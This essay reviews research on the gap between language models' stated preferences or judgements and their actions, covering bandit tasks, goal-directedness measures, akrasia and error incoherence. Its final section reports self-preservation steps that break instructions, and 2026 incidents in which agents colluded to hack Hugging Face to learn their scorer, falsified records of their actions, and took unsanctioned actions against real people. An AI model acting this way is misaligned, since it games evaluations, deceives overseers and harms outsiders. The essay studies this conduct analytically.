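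The models also seemed to value situations for what they could lead to. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations could each lead to a good or a bad ending. If the first leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, an agent that rates the good ending at 1 and the bad one at 0 should rate the starting situations at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the ratings may depend more on what the models had learned about how things usually turn out than on calculation from the stated odds.

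Some other answers resemble those of agents in earlier examples. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, as an agent that judges the future by its present values would be. They gave low ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, but not to other kinds of power, which is roughly Thorstad's attitude to banks and salaries. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later fitted hyperbolic discounting much better than discounting at a constant rate. A saver who discounted hyperbolically would plan to wait and then change her mind. But every question compared the present with one later date, so none tested whether the model would keep to a plan.

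In all of this work, the models only answered questions. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities matched the models' decisions by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much worse the other options were, and the test didn't show whether a model would make the effort to carry out its choice.

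### From answers to conduct

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that each model had a coherent ranking, then used the rankings in behavioural experiments. It reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so a model with a coherent ranking doesn't necessarily pursue what it ranks highly.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar by estimating the same preferences in two ways. One used the standard one-off decisions with which economists and psychologists measure concern for others, and the other used the models' choices in strategic games. The one-off decisions implied that the models cared more about their partner's payoff and about the environment than their choices in the games did. Every model put a high weight on the environment in the one-off decisions and a much lower one in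 the games. This could mean that the models fail to act on what they value, or that the one-off questions elicit generous answers that overstate how much they care.

There is also evidence that a model's values can affect its effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models a task that led to a donation and found that how long they persisted depended on who would receive the donation. The two results are compatible, since some preferences may affect a model's work while many others affect only its answers.

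Models may also fail to act on their moral judgements. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this by asking a model, as an observer, whether an act would be right, then putting it in a matching situation where it can perform the act. According to the paper, whether models act on their own judgement depends on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between judgement and conduct widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. Some models that do well on tests of moral judgement act destructively when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure. In these cases they fail to act on the value of restraint, so a model that follows its judgement unreliably may be more dangerous than its answers suggest.

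### Working out the best action and taking another

In the experiments so far, the judgement and the act come from separate conversations. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) study both in the same conversation in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. Their task has several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own unknown average. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, so it has to decide when to press the button that has given the best rewards so far and when to try others that might be better.

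A standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed it. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, to write out this method, compute the scores and act on them in 64 versions of the game.

The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations, but even then it usually pressed a different one. In their results, Schmied and colleagues report that it took the best action 21 per cent of the time and the "greedy" action 58 per cent, though their introduction gives the greedy share as 64 per cent. The greedy action is to press the button with the highest score among those already tried, so when it isn't the best action, the best button must be one the model has never pressed.

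So the model is mostly failing to gather information, which is one of the instrumental goals the paperclip maximiser would have. With ten buttons and room to reason in writing, it tried only 65 per cent of them on average, and without written reasoning only about 25 per cent. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, had a cruder fault. If one button appeared many times in the record of past presses, the model pressed that button again 96 per cent of the time, whatever reward it gave. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14 per cent of the time.

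Several changes narrowed the gap. Training the smaller models with rewards from the game made them explore more, and adding a bonus for trying new buttons during training raised the share of buttons they tried from 50 to 70 per cent. When the researchers had every button pressed once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model did almost as well as UCB, so it could act on information about the options when it had it.

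Gemma 2 is now an old model, and Schmied and colleagues say that larger ones need testing. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test, with three buttons, on two 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the best button in only 13.7 per cent of steps, and when it did, it pressed that button 41.6 per cent of the time. The second model, which had been trained for a different purpose, reading scientific papers, reached 16.5 and 50.3 per cent. Random choice would pick the right button a third of the time, so the first model's correct reasoning seems to have had little influence on its choice.

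Larger models that reason at length can do far better. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) set tasks that a model could complete only by calling an external tool. It measured how often a model knew what was needed but acted wrongly, minus how often it acted correctly without knowing. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly and 1.96 for the version that reasons first.

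*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the gap between knowing and doing was still the main source of error for every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model. It also found that the causes of the gap varied by system and situation. Models failed to combine facts they had read correctly, were distracted by irrelevant cues, or chose the wrong next step.

### Using less than full ability

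*STOCKTAKE* (2026) criticises earlier work for counting mismatches without measuring how much they matter, since the greedy button may yield almost as much reward as the best one. It argues that measuring the loss from a failure to act requires comparing the agent with an ideal reasoner who has exactly the same information. Its test involves hidden changes such as a shift in demand or a failing supplier. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than a policy that ignores the symptoms, and 1 if it matches the ideal reasoner.

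Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model with itself. Rohin Shah, who devised the twitching robot, is one of the authors. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

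Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average. The model would reach 17 if it used all its skill at measuring, but it actually reaches 16. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it achieves half of the improvement over random picking that its skill allows. A less skilled model that also reaches 16, but could do no better, scores 1.

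The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since surpassed, on tasks with three, four or five blocks. To estimate the models' full ability, they gave them each part of a task separately, such as finding the height of one block. Each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, which averaging reduces. For a block 8 centimetres tall, the typical error falls from 0.8 centimetres with one measurement to 0.4 with four and 0.2 with sixteen.

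Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell clearly short, particularly when they had to gather information. The models ranked in a fairly stable order across tasks. Except for the Gemini models, that order also roughly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

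The score is separate from skill. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Models become less accurate in longer conversations, but the researchers found that this did not explain the drop in measuring.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what it was capable of.

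### Whether "akrasia" fits

One of these transcripts closely resembles Bratman's example of Sam and his bottle of wine. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". It then built a poor tower. If a person had written this, we would call it akrasia, or perhaps procrastination.

But a model's actions can differ from its stated judgement for other reasons than acting against that judgement. For example, it may lack a skill. Gemma computed the right scores, but it also had to find the highest one and turn it into an action, even when that meant pressing a button it had no record of. The dieter, by contrast, knows how to order a salad. Missing skill probably explains much of the mismatch in the models, since Gemma improved so much once every button had been tried and Qwen's gap nearly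 closed when it could reason first.

Lack of ability doesn't explain everything that Everitt and colleagues found. The models they tested had already measured carefully on the separate tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with the encouraging prompt, even though the prompt contained no information about blocks. The effect of the discouraging prompt is harder to interpret, because any assistant told that the answer doesn't matter has a sensible reason to take less trouble over it.

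A model might also stop early because it is pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. If brevity matters more than an extra centimetre of tower, stopping early is a compromise between goals and, like Thorstad's decision to leave the bank alone, is not akratic.

The most serious doubt is whether the written judgement affects the action. A model writes its reasons before its action, but the action may depend on other features of the text, such as which button appeared most often. The stated reason would then resemble the "ought" of Hare's insincere speaker, who means only that most people would say so. We could test this by changing only the reason. If someone altered Gemma's computed scores so that a different button scored highest, and Gemma still pressed the same button, the scores were not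 guiding its choice.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines the internal states of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, over 3,194 decisions it made while moving around a grid with a key and a door. The aim was to find out whether bad moves came from false beliefs about the grid, odd preferences among states, or a failure to turn beliefs and preferences into action. The researchers' model of the agent's preferences predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves from its internal state before it reasoned, and 45.2 per cent from its state afterwards. Their accuracy in reading from its internal state whether it held the key fell from 100 to 89.5 per cent. Reasoning seems to have connected the agent's preferences more closely to its moves, while making part of its picture of the world less clear. Even after reasoning, more than half of its moves were not predicted, though this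 may be partly due to flaws in the researchers' model.

To show akrasia, an experimenter would also need to know the model's judgement at the moment it acts. A model that condemns an act as an observer and performs it as an agent may have changed its judgement by then, as the saver does when March arrives. The Gemma and Gemini transcripts come closer to showing the judgement at that moment than the moral experiments do. Philosophers have begun to ask a parallel question about belief. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers agents whose beliefs conflict with their own assessment of the evidence.

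When a model's actions don't match its stated preferences, the cause matters more for predicting future systems than whether the gap is called akrasia. A gap caused by missing skill should shrink as models improve, and faster if training rewards results. A gap caused by competing goals will last as long as those goals do. If stated reasons have no influence on action, expressing them better won't narrow the gap, and predictions based on what a model says will often be wrong. Experiments so far provide some evidence for each of these three causes, but none shows a language model that clearly meets the conditions for akrasia.

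### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

An agent that fails to do what people want may be consistently pursuing something else, or may not be consistently pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model many times on the same task. They divide its error into bias, which is how far its average result lies from the target, and variance, which is how much its results scatter around that average:

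error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Here is how the measure applies to three machines that are meant to cut rods 100 millimetres long.

| Lengths the machine cuts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

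Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take more thought, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

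Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

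From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to how such systems will go wrong. But they note that their tasks had well-specified targets, and they worry that bias will dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

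Scatter can also be reduced. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, without changing the bias. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again. Larger reasoning budgets helped slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that recent leading models gave highly stable answers to 20 factual questions, however the questions were framed, while models with extra training on narrow material were much less stable. This fits what Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions and suggests that inconsistency depends on the task and the training.

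Error-incoherence is different from breaking the axioms of expected utility theory, and it can't separate an agent's values from the rule it uses to choose. A dieter who gives in to cake every day errs consistently by her own standards, and the measure would class her with someone who prefers cake. Another dieter who values salad as much as she does but gives in every other day would score as partly incoherent.

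### Instrumental steps

Despite these gaps, language models do sometimes take the steps that Bostrom and Omohundro predicted. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and Dung (2026) gave ten models realistic, low-stakes computer tasks in which a step such as self-preservation would help the model but break its instructions. They varied whether anyone was monitoring, how clear the instructions were, how useful the forbidden step was, and whether an honest alternative was available.

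Such behaviour was rare across 1,680 trials, but most of the models showed it at least occasionally. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, and three tasks for 84.9 per cent. If agents pursued a means whenever it was useful, we would expect the cases to be spread more evenly. The concentration suggests that a model's training and the details of its situation matter at least as much as usefulness, although the tasks may also have differed in how much the forbidden step would help.

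Two incidents in July 2026 were much more serious. During a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from the testing organisation METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work, rather than by a wish to steal the answers.

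If that is right, the agents sought information as a means to a passing score. Many had tasks that an unnoticed error had made impossible to complete as intended. They also had a false belief about what the scorer would check, so learning how it worked would have been useful to them. Unlike Gemma, these agents were not reluctant to explore, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

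The agents' motive is an inference, based partly on what they wrote while reasoning, and stated reasons don't always drive actions. Here the reasons and actions were consistent over several days, which makes the inference more plausible than it would be for a single button press. METR also warns that it had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the enormous record. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions.

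The other incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two, both in a single run. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

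AISI says the agents behaved this way because they were persistently trying to complete the task they had been set. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, and AISI can't yet say how far they understood that the people were real.

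Neither incident shows that the agents had a stable utility function. Attributing one to Mythos 5 would require saying what it ranks highest in other circumstances, but the evidence covers only one kind of task, with a goal that the testers supplied. An agent that cared about solving the exercise only during the run could have taken the same steps, as could one with a lasting desire to win or one acting out a story about hackers. As with the twitching robot, many utility functions fit what happened. Choosing between them is even harder for the agents at OpenAI that risked their own scores for the others, since a simple desire to pass their own tests would not explain that behaviour.

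The variation between runs is a further reason for doubt. Nine of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions must have involved Mythos 5, so it took such actions in about 21 per cent of its runs. The runs were not identical, so a maximiser with fixed values might produce this variation, but an agent without fixed values might too. If we score a run as 1 when the agent takes an unsanctioned action and 0 when it doesn't, with 0 as the target, variance accounts for about 79 per cent of Mythos 5's error on the measure used by Hägele and colleagues.

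Within its worst run, though, the agent behaved coherently. It kept at one line of action through repeated setbacks and changed its approach when people challenged it. An agent can therefore be inconsistent from one run to the next and still pursue a means persistently in the run where it matters. To do that, it needs only a goal that lasts long enough to finish the job, not a utility function that covers every outcome.

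It is also unclear whether these agents were weak-willed about restraint. According to METR, agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. But someone can recognise that an act is out of bounds and still judge it the best thing to do, as Jimmy did with his mousse. We could call the agents akratic only if we knew that they judged it better, all things considered, to stay out of the attack.
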